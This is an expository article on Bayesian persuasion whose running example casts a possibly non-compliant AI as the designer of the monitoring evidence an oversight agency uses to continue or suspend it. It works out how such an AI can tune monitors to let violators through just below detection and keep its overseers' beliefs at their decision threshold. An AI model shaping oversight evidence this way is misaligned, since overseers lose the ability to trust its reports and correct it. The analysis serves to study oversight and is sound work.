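# Bayesian persuasion and information design when the sender controls the evidence

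## The model: one party designs the evidence, the other acts on it

Bayesian persuasion is a model in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several parties do. One party chooses how evidence about some fact will be produced. Another party sees the evidence and then takes an action that matters to both. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gave the model its name and present form. The word "Bayesian" describes the party that acts, who revises her beliefs as probability theory requires. She knows that the other party arranged the evidence to suit himself, but he can often still influence her choice in his favor without lying.

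*Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) places the model among the ways of influencing what people do. One can change their incentives by payment or threat, make an action easier for them, or change what they know. Bayesian persuasion covers only the last, so the party that designs the evidence cannot pay the other or change what any outcome is worth to her. Economists also use the term "information design", mostly when the designer is a public planner or several people act on the evidence. They have used the model to study bank stress tests, school grades, medical research and the placing of speed traps.

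A similar situation would arise if people made an agreement with a superintelligent AI and then had to judge whether it had kept the terms. Logs, monitoring tools and summaries would probably depend on systems that the AI runs, or at least understands better than its overseers do. The AI would then have a lot of influence over what evidence exists.

### The parts of the model

Suppose an AI has agreed to terms, and a human agency reviewing the arrangement must either continue or suspend it. The AI is the sender, which designs the evidence, and the agency is the receiver, which sees the evidence and acts on it. The agency wants to know the state, which is either that the AI complied with the terms or that it violated them. Before seeing any evidence, the agency assigns compliance a probability of 0.6, called its prior.

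The payoffs are as follows.

| | AI complied (prior 0.6) | AI violated (prior 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Agency continues | agency +1, AI 1 | agency −9, AI 1 |
| Agency suspends | agency 0, AI 0 | agency 0, AI 0 |

The AI wants the agency to continue, whatever the AI has done. These numbers are assumptions that keep the arithmetic easy, so the results apply only within the model and don't estimate how a real AI would behave.

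If the agency assigns probability p to the AI having complied, its expected payoff from continuing is p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9. This is zero or more only when p is at least 0.9, so 0.9 is the agency's threshold. At exactly 0.9 the agency is indifferent, and the example follows Kamenica and Gentzkow's convention that an indifferent receiver does what the sender prefers. At the prior of 0.6, the agency's expected payoff from continuing is −3, so without evidence it suspends and the AI gets nothing. The AI therefore has a reason to supply evidence.

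It supplies an evidence design, a rule that sets how likely each possible report is in each state. The report is the single result that the agency sees, such as "all clear" or "alarm". (Kamenica and Gentzkow call the design a "signal"; other economists say "experiment" or "information structure".) In practice, a design could consist of decisions about which logs to keep, how often to sample them, what an automated monitor flags and which questions an auditor may ask. Only the probabilities matter for the mathematics.

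Suppose a monitor gives "all clear" 90 percent of the time when the AI complied and 20 percent of the time when it violated. Picture 100 arrangements like this one. In 60 of them the AI complied, and 54 of those produce an "all clear". In the other 40 the AI violated the terms, and 8 of those produce an "all clear" as well. So 54 of the 62 all clears come from compliance. Bayes' rule is this division written with probabilities:

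P(complied, given "all clear") = (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.54 / 0.62 ≈ 0.87

The agency's posterior, the probability it assigns to compliance after seeing the report, is 0.87. The agency still suspends, because 0.87 is below 0.9. If the monitor cleared only 10 percent of violations, the posterior after "all clear" would be 54/58, or about 0.93, and the agency would continue.

Odds give a quicker check. A prior of 0.6 means odds of 3 to 2 in favour of compliance, and the threshold of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the probability of the report under compliance divided by its probability under violation. Getting from 1.5 to 9 requires a ratio of 6, so an "all clear" persuades this agency only if a compliant AI is at least six times as likely to receive it as a violating one. The monitor that clears 20 percent of violations has a ratio of 4.5,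 which is too low, and the one that clears 10 percent has a ratio of 9, which is enough.

### Who moves when

Kamenica sets out the order of play in six steps. In the running example, the AI chooses an evidence design, which the agency observes. Chance then determines the state and draws a report according to the design. The agency sees the report and acts. The AI makes no choices after the design, so the agency faces an ordinary probability problem and does not have to guess what the AI meant by a given report.

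An AI presumably knows whether it is cheating, which raises the question of whether the model still applies when the sender knows the state before designing the evidence. Kamenica discusses a school that already knows each student's ability when it sets a grading policy. He argues that this does no harm as long as the policy is public and the student body is large enough that nobody doubts the overall spread of ability. That argument doesn't extend to a single AI in a single agreement. If the AI picked the monitor after breaking the terms, its choice would itself be a clue. The model fits the example best if the AI settles the evidence design when it signs, before it could have broken the terms.

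### The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced their result with a courtroom example. A judge must convict or acquit a defendant. She gets 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A prosecutor gets 1 if she convicts and 0 if she acquits, regardless of the truth. Both initially believe the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate (whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run, what to ask an expert witness), and the law requires him to report the full outcome.

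If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits everybody. Under full disclosure, an evidence design that tells the judge the state for certain, she convicts the 30 percent who are guilty. The prosecutor's best investigation flags every guilty defendant and 3 in 7 innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it flags all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent, so a flagged defendant has an even chance of being guilty. That is just enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts 60 percent of defendants even though she knows that 70 percent are innocent.

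The judge rightly convicts 30 defendants and rightly acquits 40, so 70 of her 100 verdicts are correct. She would also have got 70 right by ignoring the investigation and acquitting everyone. The evidence therefore doesn't make her verdicts more accurate, but it doubles the prosecutor's convictions compared with full disclosure. Being suspicious doesn't help her, because a flagged defendant really does have a 50 percent chance of being guilty and she has already allowed for the prosecutor's motives. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no other investigation serves him as well.

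In the running example, the AI plays the prosecutor's role, and "continue" replaces "convict". The agency's threshold is higher than the judge's, 0.9 instead of 0.5, but its prior is also more favourable.

### What the model takes for granted

Six assumptions hold the model up. Later sections drop each of them.

The sender and receiver share a prior. In the example, the AI and the agency both start by assigning compliance a probability of 0.6. Kamenica reports work by Alonso and Camara that relaxes this assumption. They find that when the two parties start from different beliefs, the sender still gains from designing the evidence in a broad class of cases, even when the receiver's mistake already favours the sender.

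The receiver knows the evidence design. Without the figures of 90 and 20 percent, the agency could not have worked out 0.87. *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment* (2026) separates this condition from how much the designer knows and how firmly the announced policy is enforced, which are easy to confuse with it. The distinction matters for an AI because the AI might be unable to depart from a monitor that nobody outside understands, or the agency might understand the monitor completely while the AI can still replace it.

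The model assumes that the sender cannot depart from the design he announced or misreport its result, which game theorists call commitment. Kamenica and Gentzkow concede that this assumption is strong and give cases where it roughly holds. In *Brady v. Maryland* the US Supreme Court held that a prosecutor must disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Medical journals require researchers to register a clinical trial before they enrol anyone, and a drinks company that runs a public taste test lets its audience watch the result arrive. These cases all rely on a court, a registry or an audience that the sender does not control, and an AI that writes the logs may face no such check. The model still gives an upper bound on what that AI could gain from a rational receiver by communication alone, because Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a sender with commitment gains at least as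 much as he would in any other communication game.

The model assumes that nature fixes the state. A defendant's guilt fits this assumption because it predates the trial, but compliance is something the AI does. The running example therefore assumes that the AI's training has already settled whether it will honour the terms, with a 60 percent chance that it will. This is a real simplification, since an AI that could choose might well look at the monitor before deciding.

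There is one sender. No other AI reports on the facts, and the agency has no test of its own.

Finally, the receiver is rational. The agency applies Bayes' rule without error and then takes whichever action has the higher expected payoff.

A reader might add a seventh assumption, that the sender can produce evidence as revealing as he likes. Kamenica and Gentzkow regard this as harmless because one can redefine the state as the result of the most informative test the sender could run. For the agency, "complied" would then mean "would have passed the most informative test available", and the model would leave out any violation that no available test can catch.

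### Where it came from

The mathematics of Bayesian persuasion is older than the name and began in work on arms control. Between 1966 and 1968, the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency hired a group of economists, including Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns, to study the game theory of disarmament. According to Kamenica, one worry was that American negotiating strategy over a series of conferences might reveal facts about the American arsenal. In a review of the 1995 book that collected the group's work, the game theorist Sylvain Sorin recalled that the reports had been often quoted but very hard to obtain.

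Aumann and Maschler studied two players who repeatedly play the same game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The game is drawn at random from a short list, and only one player knows which it is. If he uses this knowledge, his opponent can infer it from his moves, but he gains nothing from it if he hides it completely, so he often does best by revealing part of it. To work out how much to reveal, he chooses a distribution of beliefs for his opponent that averages to the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe this problem as mathematically analogous to their own. For decades, the method was confined to the study of repeated games.

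Isabelle Brocas and Juan Carrillo came close to the modern model in 2007, but their sender has only a single test with two possible results and decides how many times to run it. Luis Rayo and Ilya Segal, in 2010, let the sender commit to a disclosure rule in advance, under particular assumptions about payoffs and with a receiver who privately knows something about her own preferences. According to *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026), the best rule in their model typically sends the same message for different states. Kamenica and Gentzkow removed the restrictions on tests and payoffs, which made the problem easier, because the Aumann and Maschler method works only when the sender can choose any design.

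### Uses in the study of AI

Researchers have put AI systems in both roles. In *Efficient Model-agnostic Alignment via Bayesian Persuasion* (2024), a small language model is the sender and picks information that leads a larger one, the receiver, to better answers. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) uses the theory to measure how well language models persuade. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025), the persuading model makes no prior commitment and instead explains its evidence design during the conversation. This tells the receiver what the design is supposed to be, but the receiver has to take the sender's word for it.

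The work nearest to the agency's problem assumes that the AI's aims differ from the human's. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, study one person who consults several AIs, each with its own bias. They interpret commitment as fixing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and deploying it. This plausibly explains why an AI could be unable to change its rule midway, but it gives less support to the assumption that the receiver knows the rule, since people who hold the weights still cannot simply read off them how the model will behave. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, study a single misaligned AI that sees a string of yes-or-no facts and wants the human to guess "yes" as often as possible. They ask how much the human can still learn when the AI picks the evidence that is best for itself.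 *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) proposes information design as one foundation for a theory of AI evaluations, but notes that existing frameworks assume players who never forget, an assumption that some AI tests violate.

*The Compliance Gap* (2026) studies AI systems that promise to follow instructions about process and then do not, and it treats their assurances as Bayesian persuasion. It argues that training on human approval rewards whatever text makes users believe the system complied, so training acts as the designer of the evidence. The comparison is a fair description of where the incentive comes from, but it is less clear whether it explains why people believe the assurances. If a system gives the same assurance whether or not it complied, the ratio in Bayes' rule is 1, and a rational user who knows this keeps her prior. In the running example,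 the agency would remain at 0.6 and suspend. Such an assurance works only if the user is wrong about how the system produces it, which violates either the assumption that the design is known or the assumption that the receiver is rational.

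## Why the receiver's beliefs are right on average, and what that leaves open

A sender who chooses the evidence can move the receiver's belief a long way up or down, but can't change its average. In 100 arrangements, the monitor that clears 90 percent of compliant AIs and 20 percent of violating ones gives 62 all clears, each of which raises the probability of compliance to about 0.87. The other 38 reports are alarms. Only 6 of those are for compliant AIs, so an alarm lowers the probability to about 0.16. Weighting each posterior by how often it occurs gives 0.54 + 0.06 = 0.6, which is the prior.

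### Bayes plausibility

The same is true of every evidence design. Bayes' rule divides by the probability of the report, so multiplying the posterior by that probability leaves the probability that the AI complied and the report occurred. Each case produces exactly one report, so adding up over all possible reports (written Σ) covers every way in which the AI can have complied:

Σ P(report) × P(complied, given report) = Σ P(complied and report) = P(complied)

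Kamenica and Gentzkow call a set of posteriors Bayes plausible if it averages to the prior in this way.

Bayes plausibility rules out evidence that can only bring good news. If the agency knows that the next report will raise its belief, it should already hold a higher belief. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, makes the same point about deliberation: "If you know where you're going, you're already there." The requirement also limits how far frequent good news can raise the agency's belief. If 95 percent of audits end favourably, a favourable result can raise it from 0.6 to at most 0.6/0.95, or about 0.63.

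### Building a design from the beliefs it should produce

Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove the converse: for any set of posteriors that averages to the prior, some evidence design produces it. Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, call the two results together the splitting lemma. The proof of the converse supplies a formula for building the design:

P(report, given state) = posterior for the state after the report × P(report) / prior for the state

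Suppose the AI is trying to design evidence that leaves the agency with a posterior of 0.9 two times in three and 0 one time in three. These posteriors average to the prior of 0.6, so such a design exists, and the formula gives each cell of it.

| | AI complied (prior 0.6) | AI violated (prior 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| "All clear" (two times in three) | 0.9 × 2/3 ÷ 0.6 = 1 | 0.1 × 2/3 ÷ 0.4 = 1/6 |
| Alarm (one time in three) | 0 × 1/3 ÷ 0.6 = 0 | 1 × 1/3 ÷ 0.4 = 5/6 |

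A compliant AI always gets an "all clear", and a violating one gets it one time in six. This design suits the AI because it clears every compliant AI and as many violators as the agency's threshold allows.

The probabilities in each column of the table add up to 1 only because the chosen posteriors average to the prior. Suppose the AI instead tried to put the agency's belief at 0.9 nine times in ten and at 0 the rest of the time. The average would be 0.81, above the prior of 0.6. The formula would then give a compliant AI an "all clear" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.35, which is impossible.

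Bayes' rule requires only that the receiver's posteriors average to the prior. Subject to that, the sender can spread them as widely as he likes and place them at the beliefs where the receiver's behaviour changes.

### Calibration and good decisions

If there are 300 arrangements under the AI's design, the AI complies in 180 and gets an "all clear" every time. It violates the terms in the other 120, which produce 20 all clears and 100 alarms. The AI complied in 180 of the 200 cases with an all clear, or 90 percent, which matches the agency's posterior of 0.9. Kamenica describes the receiver's beliefs as well calibrated, meaning that across all the cases in which she assigned a state a given probability, the state should turn out to be true in that share of them.

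Calibration is a property of groups of cases, so a calibrated belief can still mislead in an individual case. In the 20 arrangements where a violator gets an "all clear", the agency's belief that the AI complied rises from 0.6 to 0.9, further from the truth. On average, the evidence moves the agency's belief toward the truth in both states, to 0.9 when the AI complied and 0.15 when it violated. But the agency still continues with a violator in 20 of 300 arrangements, or 6.7 percent, and it cannot distinguish those 20 from the 180 in which a compliant AI gets an "all clear".

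Calibrated beliefs also don't guarantee good decisions. If the agency sees no evidence and keeps its estimate that an AI complies at 0.6, it is perfectly calibrated, because 60 percent of the AIs comply. Under full disclosure its posteriors are always 0 or 1, and these are calibrated too. So an agency that checks only whether its beliefs match the frequencies can't tell whether it is receiving all the available information or none.

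Research on prediction in computer science seems to offer the receiver a stronger guarantee. Feng and Tang (2025), in *Persuasive Calibration*, report as well established that people who take calibrated predictions at face value and act on them have low regret. Regret is how much better they could have done, looking back, with some other way of choosing. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a weaker requirement, that predictions be unbiased across all the cases where they lead the receiver to take a given action. The regret there is swap regret, the amount the receiver could have gained by replacing one of her actions with another everywhere she took it.

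The agency has no swap regret under the AI's design, because no other rule for acting on these reports would have earned it more. If it had suspended after every "all clear", it would have given up 180 points from compliant AIs and avoided 20 losses of 9 points each, which also come to 180. If it had continued after every alarm, it would have lost 900 points. With full disclosure it would have earned 180 points over the same 300 arrangements, but it earned zero. Regret doesn't capture this loss because it measures only how well the agency used the reports it received, and the loss came from information that the reports left out.

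Calibration also has to be exact. Feng and Tang study a designer who may miscalibrate predictions slightly while the person acting on them takes them at face value. When the designer's payoff depends only on the prediction, her best predictor overstates high probabilities, understates low ones, and is accurate in the middle. If she may not miscalibrate at all, the problem reduces to ordinary Bayesian persuasion.

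In the running example, suppose the stated probabilities may differ from the actual ones by 0.03 on average. The AI could then clear 30 violators in 300 arrangements instead of 20 and label every "all clear" as 0.9, although only 86 percent of the cleared AIs complied. The agency would lose 0.3 points per arrangement, so it would do better to ignore the reports.

### What the evidence is worth to the receiver

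When calibration is exact and the receiver knows the design, evidence can't lower her expected payoff. Pan and colleagues give the short argument, which is that she can always ignore the report and do what she would have done without it. A fuller version compares two ways of choosing. Without evidence, the agency picks a single action for all cases. With evidence, it picks the best action separately for each report:

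Σ P(report) × (best expected payoff given that report) ≥ best single action's expected payoff

The receiver's expected payoff with the evidence is at least as high as without it. The receiver could choose the same action after every report, and because the posteriors average to the prior, the best such action gives the same expected payoff as choosing without evidence.

The statistician I. J. Good published a proof of this in 1967. Skyrms traces the idea to two manuscript pages that the philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s. The preamble to the 1990 publication of Ramsey's *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* describes collecting evidence as gambling with one's expectation, a gamble that is always worth taking if the information is free.

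The theorem leaves open the possibility that the evidence is worth nothing, which is what happens in both running cases.

| Receiver's expected payoff | No evidence | Sender's design | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Judge | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |

Under the AI's design, the agency earns 1 point in 60 percent of arrangements and loses 9 points in 6.7 percent, so its average payoff is zero. Under full disclosure, it continues with all the compliant AIs and no others, for an average of 0.6 points. In the courtroom example, the judge reaches the correct verdict 70 percent of the time, and full disclosure would raise that to 100 percent.

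When the agency's belief that the AI is compliant is below 0.9, it suspends the AI and gets 0. Above 0.9 it lets the AI continue, and its expected payoff rises in a straight line to 1 at certainty. Evidence therefore benefits the agency only if it sometimes pushes the belief above 0.9. The AI's "all clear" raises the belief to exactly 0.9, so the agency gains nothing from it. The cruder monitor, which clears 90 percent of compliant AIs and 10 percent of violators, would raise the belief to 0.93 when it clears an AI, and the agency would gain 0.18 on average. The judge also gains nothing from the prosecutor's investigation. Her best expected payoff falls in a straight line from 1 when she is certain of innocence to 0.5 when guilt is an even bet. The investigation always moves her to one end of that line or the other, so her average payoff stays the same.

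According to Skyrms, free information has no value when the same action would be best whatever the result. This applies to the agency even though it continues after an "all clear" and suspends after an alarm, because after an "all clear" suspending is exactly as good for it as continuing. The evidence changes the agency's decision in two cases out of three, and only the AI gains from the change. The 100 alarms are accurate, but they concern AIs that the agency would have suspended anyway.

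Kamenica and Gentzkow conclude from this guarantee that if persuasion systematically harms the people who receive it, limited rationality may be the reason. An agency that kept losing by acting on all clears could infer that it was misjudging something, possibly the design of the evidence.

But persuasion can't leave receivers worse off than no evidence if their only mistake is to move too little from the prior. Pan and colleagues prove this for receivers whose belief is a weighted average of the prior and the correct posterior. With two actions, the reason is that an agency that discounts evidence continues only when the evidence is stronger than it needs to be to justify continuing.

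Such an agency can even benefit from its bias. Suppose it gives the correct posterior a weight of 0.8 and the prior a weight of 0.2. The AI's "all clear" would leave its belief at 0.84, so it would suspend. An AI that knew this would have to offer an "all clear" with a correct posterior of 0.975, and the agency would then gain about 0.46 per arrangement. But the sender's knowledge of the bias doesn't always help the receiver. Pan and colleagues also construct a case with three possible actions in which the receiver does worse when the sender knows her bias than when he assumes she reasons perfectly.

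Good's theorem needs more than a rational receiver. Skyrms points out that looking must not change the fact in question, and he recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello lights his only match to make sure it is dry. The blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a harder case. A reliable predictor puts $1 in a black box if she expects you to look out of the window before choosing a box, and $2 in a white box if she expects you not to. You think the two predictions equally likely. If you don't look, you take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. Looking tells you nothing useful, but it convinces you that she expected it, so you take the black box, which was worth only 50 cents on average by your earlier beliefs. An AI that changed its behavior depending on whether the agency would inspect it could create a similar problem.

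The receiver must also trust her future self to reason properly. Skyrms's example is Ulysses, who expects the sirens' song to convince him that the rocks are harmless. He rightly treats that belief as worthless in advance and has himself tied up. The theorem covers reports that the agency processes by Bayes' rule, so it gives no reason to listen to messages that might damage the agency's judgement, which a superintelligence might be able to produce.

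### A decision the agency cannot reverse

Averages are reassuring when gains have time to offset losses. Under the AI's design, the agency continues with a violator in 1 arrangement out of 15. If it oversaw ten separate arrangements, the chance of continuing with at least one violator would be about 50 percent. If the agency loses 9 points for each mistake but can carry on, its gains from compliant AIs make up for the losses. If a single mistake ends its ability to act, it never collects the later gains.

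The usual answer is that the payoffs should already reflect this. Suppose that continuing with a violator loses the agency 99 points instead of 9. The threshold rises to 0.99, and the AI can then clear only 1 violator in 66, so the agency continues with a violator in about 0.6 percent of arrangements, down from 6.7 percent. But the agency's expected payoff is still zero, so it gains nothing from the evidence, because the AI clears violators until the risk cancels the benefit.

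The case for maximising expected payoff doesn't depend on the choice being repeated. Skyrms's defence of free evidence rests on coherence, meaning that someone with consistent beliefs and preferences must value such evidence even for a single choice. This shows only that the agency acts sensibly given its own beliefs and preferences, and leaves open whether its prior of 0.6 was reasonable.

For the first agreement with a superintelligence there would be no earlier cases to count, so the prior would be a judgement. Suppose that AIs trained in this way actually comply only 40 percent of the time. An "all clear" from the same design should then leave a posterior of 0.8. An agency that still believed 0.9 and continued would lose 0.5 points per arrangement on average. If the AIs actually complied 80 percent of the time, it would gain 0.5 points.

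An agency might respond by admitting that it has no single prior, only a range such as 0.4 to 0.8. This is honest, but it gives up part of the guarantee. Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that Good's theorem doesn't extend to people with imprecise beliefs under the plausible theories of how they should decide, so such people may have reason to turn down free evidence. In the running example, an "all clear" would leave this agency with a range from 0.8 to 0.96, which includes the threshold, so the report alone wouldn't settle what to do.

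Being averse to risk as such also has a disadvantage. An agency that maximises its expected payoff and would suspend at the prior can't end up continuing after every possible report, because every posterior would then be at least 0.9 and they couldn't average to the prior of 0.6. *Persuading Risk-Conscious Agents* (2022) notes that this protection applies to receivers who maximise expected utility. A traveller might dislike uncertainty so much that she would take a road if she knew the delay, whether short or long, but avoid it if she didn't. A sender who wants her on that road can get her to take it every time by telling her the delay, though she isn't necessarily worse off.

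A better reason for caution is that the agency can often reverse a decision to suspend but may be unable to reverse a decision to continue. The model gives the agency one choice at one moment. Skyrms assumes that the evidence doesn't change the available options, and he extends the theorem to an endless series of free observations followed by a single decision. A long run of evidence can therefore help the agency with a one-time decision, but only if the evidence arrives before the decision.

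A perfect check is worth most to the agency just after an "all clear", because the AI's design leaves the agency's belief exactly at the threshold for continuing. At that posterior of 0.9, continuing has an expected value of zero. If the agency could instead keep the arrangement suspended, learn the truth for certain and then decide, it would expect 0.9 points, compared with 0.6 for the same check before any report. Kamenica and Gentzkow similarly note that the judge would gain from even a small amount of further information after the prosecutor's investigation flags a defendant. In both cases the gain requires information from a source the sender doesn't control. The agency must also be able to restart the arrangement after the check.

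## How the sender finds the evidence that suits it best

The design that clears every compliant AI and one violator in six leads the agency to continue in two arrangements out of three. An AI looking for a better design, perhaps one with five different reports instead of two, can't check every design because there are infinitely many. Kamenica and Gentzkow avoid this search by plotting what the sender gets against what the receiver believes. They can then find the best design by drawing a straight line on the plot.

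### The payoff curve and the line above it

Let μ denote the probability that the agency assigns to compliance after seeing the report. This belief determines the agency's action, which determines the AI's payoff. Plotted against μ, the payoff is 0 until μ reaches 0.9, where it jumps to 1 and stays there. In other problems, the sender also cares about the state itself. Kamenica notes that the belief then determines both the receiver's action and the payoff the sender should expect from that action.

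Every design amounts to a set of posteriors that average to the prior, and the AI's expected payoff is the average height of the payoff curve at those posteriors. Suppose a design leaves the agency with a posterior of either 0.55 or 0.9. The posterior of 0.9 must occur one time in seven for the average to be 0.6, so the AI's expected payoff is 1/7. On the graph, this is the height at 0.6 of the straight line joining the curve's points at 0.55 and 0.9. If the lower posterior drops to 0.3, the line is higher at 0.6 and the expected payoff rises to 1/2. If it drops to 0, the lowest possible posterior, the expected payoff is 2/3.

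The concave closure is the lowest concave curve that lies on or above the payoff curve, like a string pulled tight over the top of it. (A curve is concave if a straight line between two of its points never passes above it.) In the running example, the closure rises in a straight line from 0 at μ = 0 to 1 at μ = 0.9, then stays at 1. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the closure's height at the prior is the most the sender can get. Aumann and Maschler called this method concavification.

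The line μ/0.9 lies on or above the payoff curve everywhere, so the AI's average payoff can't exceed the line's average height at the posteriors a design produces. Because the line is straight, that average equals its height at the average posterior, which is the prior, 0.6. The AI's average payoff is therefore at most 0.6/0.9 = 2/3 for any number of reports, and the design with posteriors of 0 and 0.9 reaches this bound.

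The AI never needs more reports than the agency has actions. If two reports both lead the agency to continue, the AI can merge them into one. The merged report's posterior lies between the two original posteriors, so it is also at least 0.9 and the agency still continues. Kamenica and Gentzkow use this argument to show that the sender needs only reports that recommend an action, which the receiver then has good reason to follow.

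### Varying the prior and the threshold

Let p be the prior and q the threshold, with p below q. The AI's best design gives every compliant AI an "all clear" and adds violators until the posterior after an "all clear" falls to q. Compliant AIs then make up a share q of the all clears, so

P(agency continues) = p/q

A share 1 − q of the all clears are for violators, so

P(agency continues with a violator) = p(1 − q)/q

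With q at 0.9, every nine compliant AIs provide cover for one violator.

| Prior | Threshold | Agency continues | Agency continues with a violator | Share of violators cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 33.3% | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 66.7% | 6.7% | 16.7% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 88.9% | 8.9% | 44.4% |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 100% | 5% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 85.7% | 25.7% | 64.3% |
| 0.6 | 0.99 | 60.6% | 0.6% | 1.5% |

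Raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.99 almost eliminates the agency's mistakes but lowers the AI's chance of continuing only from 66.7 to 60.6 percent. The AI would still much rather supply the better evidence than face suspension, so an agency that could promise a stricter threshold in advance would learn more.

As the prior rises toward the threshold, the share of violators that the AI's evidence catches falls, from 95 percent at a prior of 0.3 to 56 percent at 0.8. The agency makes more mistakes even though there are fewer violators. Its mistakes peak at 10 percent of arrangements when the prior reaches 0.9. Beyond that the agency continues with everyone, and mistakes fall only because there are fewer violators.

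### An AI that the agency already trusts

Suppose the prior is 0.95. The agency would continue without any evidence, which already gives the AI its maximum payoff of 1, so the AI's best design reveals nothing. The agency's expected payoff is 10 × 0.95 − 9 = 0.5. Under full disclosure it would be 0.95, because the agency would stop the 5 violators in every 100 arrangements and avoid losing 9 points on each.

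Some other designs would serve the AI just as well, such as one that leaves the agency's belief at 0.9 half the time and at 1 the other half. These designs don't help the agency either, because it continues after every report. Yachbes and Tardos find the same pattern in their model. They show that when the facts are independent and the human's prior already favours "yes", the AI's best scheme always recommends "yes".

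The agency can't treat the silence as a bad sign, because in the model the AI chooses the design before the state is known. Silence is best for it whether or not it later turns out to be a violator. An honest AI with the payoffs in the running example would also stay silent.

The silence can harm the agency if its prior is wrong. Suppose the agency believes that 95 percent of such AIs comply, but only 85 percent do. It would lose 0.5 points per arrangement on average and never get an alarm. An agency with a prior of 0.6 could notice an error more easily. It expects all clears in 67 percent of arrangements, but if only 40 percent of the AIs complied, the same design would give all clears in 50 percent. Over enough arrangements, the agency would see the difference. The agency with the 0.95 prior gets no such statistic, so it would have to learn about violations from their consequences or from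 a source the AI doesn't control.

The agency is better off when it trusts the AI more, but only because the AI is then more likely to comply. Its payoff is 0.5 at a prior of 0.95 and zero at 0.6. Full disclosure would add p to the agency's payoff under the AI's best design when the prior p is below the threshold, and 9(1 − p) when it is above. That is 0.3 at a prior of 0.3, 0.9 at 0.9 and 0.45 at 0.95. An agency with a limited budget for independent checks would therefore gain the most from them where it is only just willing to continue. It would gain less from checking the AIs it trusts least, because it suspends most of those anyway.

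### When persuasion pays, and what the best evidence looks like

Few real problems have only two states and two actions, so Kamenica and Gentzkow look for properties that hold more widely. They show in Proposition 2 that the sender can gain only if there is some information he would share, meaning that if he privately learned it, he would rather have the receiver act on it than on her prior. At a prior of 0.6, the AI would share proof that it complied. At 0.95, the agency already continues and no news could improve on that outcome, so the AI has nothing it would share and can't gain.

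This condition is necessary but not always sufficient. The sender is sure to gain if the receiver also prefers her default action by some definite margin. He can then occasionally give her good news and balance it with bad news too slight to change her action. In the design with posteriors of 0.55 and 0.9, the agency suspends at 0.55 just as it would have at 0.6, so the bad news doesn't make the AI worse off. When the receiver has a finite number of actions, she has such a margin at almost every prior.

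By Proposition 4, if the sender's best design ever leads the receiver to take the action the sender likes least, the receiver is certain that it is the right action. In the running example, every alarm goes to a violator. If a design sometimes gave compliant AIs an alarm, the sender could do better by clearing them, because having more compliant AIs among those cleared would let it clear more violators too.

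In this model, a monitor that never accuses an innocent AI is exactly the one a persuading AI would build. An agency might think such a monitor is good, but the absence of false alarms doesn't show how many violators get through. Kamenica reports an exception found by Kosterina. If the sender doesn't know the receiver's prior and plans for the least favourable one, the receiver may take the action the sender dislikes while still in some doubt.

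According to Proposition 5, if the receiver has finitely many actions, the sender gains from persuasion and the payoffs contain no coincidental ties, then the receiver is indifferent between two actions at any other belief the best design produces. This is why an "all clear" leaves the agency's belief at 0.9 and no higher. Kamenica and Gentzkow compare this to a car dealer who tells some customers that a model isn't for them. His frankness makes the others more willing to buy, and ideally he leaves them only just willing, so that he captures the whole benefit of the sale.

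The AI would also gain nothing by adding evidence after the report. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the concave closure touches the payoff curve at every belief the best design produces, so further evidence can't raise the sender's payoff. If the agency asked for more detail after an "all clear", the AI could only lose by giving detail that mattered. The receiver's indifference is less robust than the other properties. If she has private information, the sender can't tell exactly where she will switch from one action to another, and his best evidence may leave her with a clear preference.

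If the payoff curve is concave, every line segment between two of its points lies on or below the curve, so the sender can't do better than revealing nothing. If the curve is convex, every such segment lies on or above it, so full disclosure is best.

Suppose that the agency, instead of only continuing or suspending the AI, can set its autonomy at any level from 0 to 1, and wants 1 for a compliant AI and 0 for a violator. If the agency's loss is the square of the error, it sets the level equal to its belief that the AI is compliant. At a prior of 0.6, an AI whose payoff is the square root of its autonomy would get 0.77 by revealing nothing and 0.6 on average by revealing everything. An AI whose payoff is the square of its autonomy would get 0.36 by revealing nothing and 0.6 on average by revealing everything. If the payoff equalled the autonomy, the payoff curve would be a straight line and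 no design would make a difference to the AI. Kamenica and Gentzkow remark that the gain from persuasion may become arbitrarily small as the receiver's set of actions grows. In the running example, the AI's gain comes from a sharp jump in the agency's behaviour at a belief of 0.9.

### Why closer interests can mean less evidence

Kamenica and Gentzkow's lobbying example shows how the conflict of interest shapes disclosure. A politician chooses a policy between 0 and 1, and the state ω is the policy that would be best for society. She loses the square of the distance between her policy and ω. A lobbyist commissions a study of ω and loses the square of the distance between her policy and his own favourite, which is

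αω + (1 − α)ω*

Here ω* is a fixed position above 1, more extreme than any policy she could choose, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how much his favourite policy depends on the facts.

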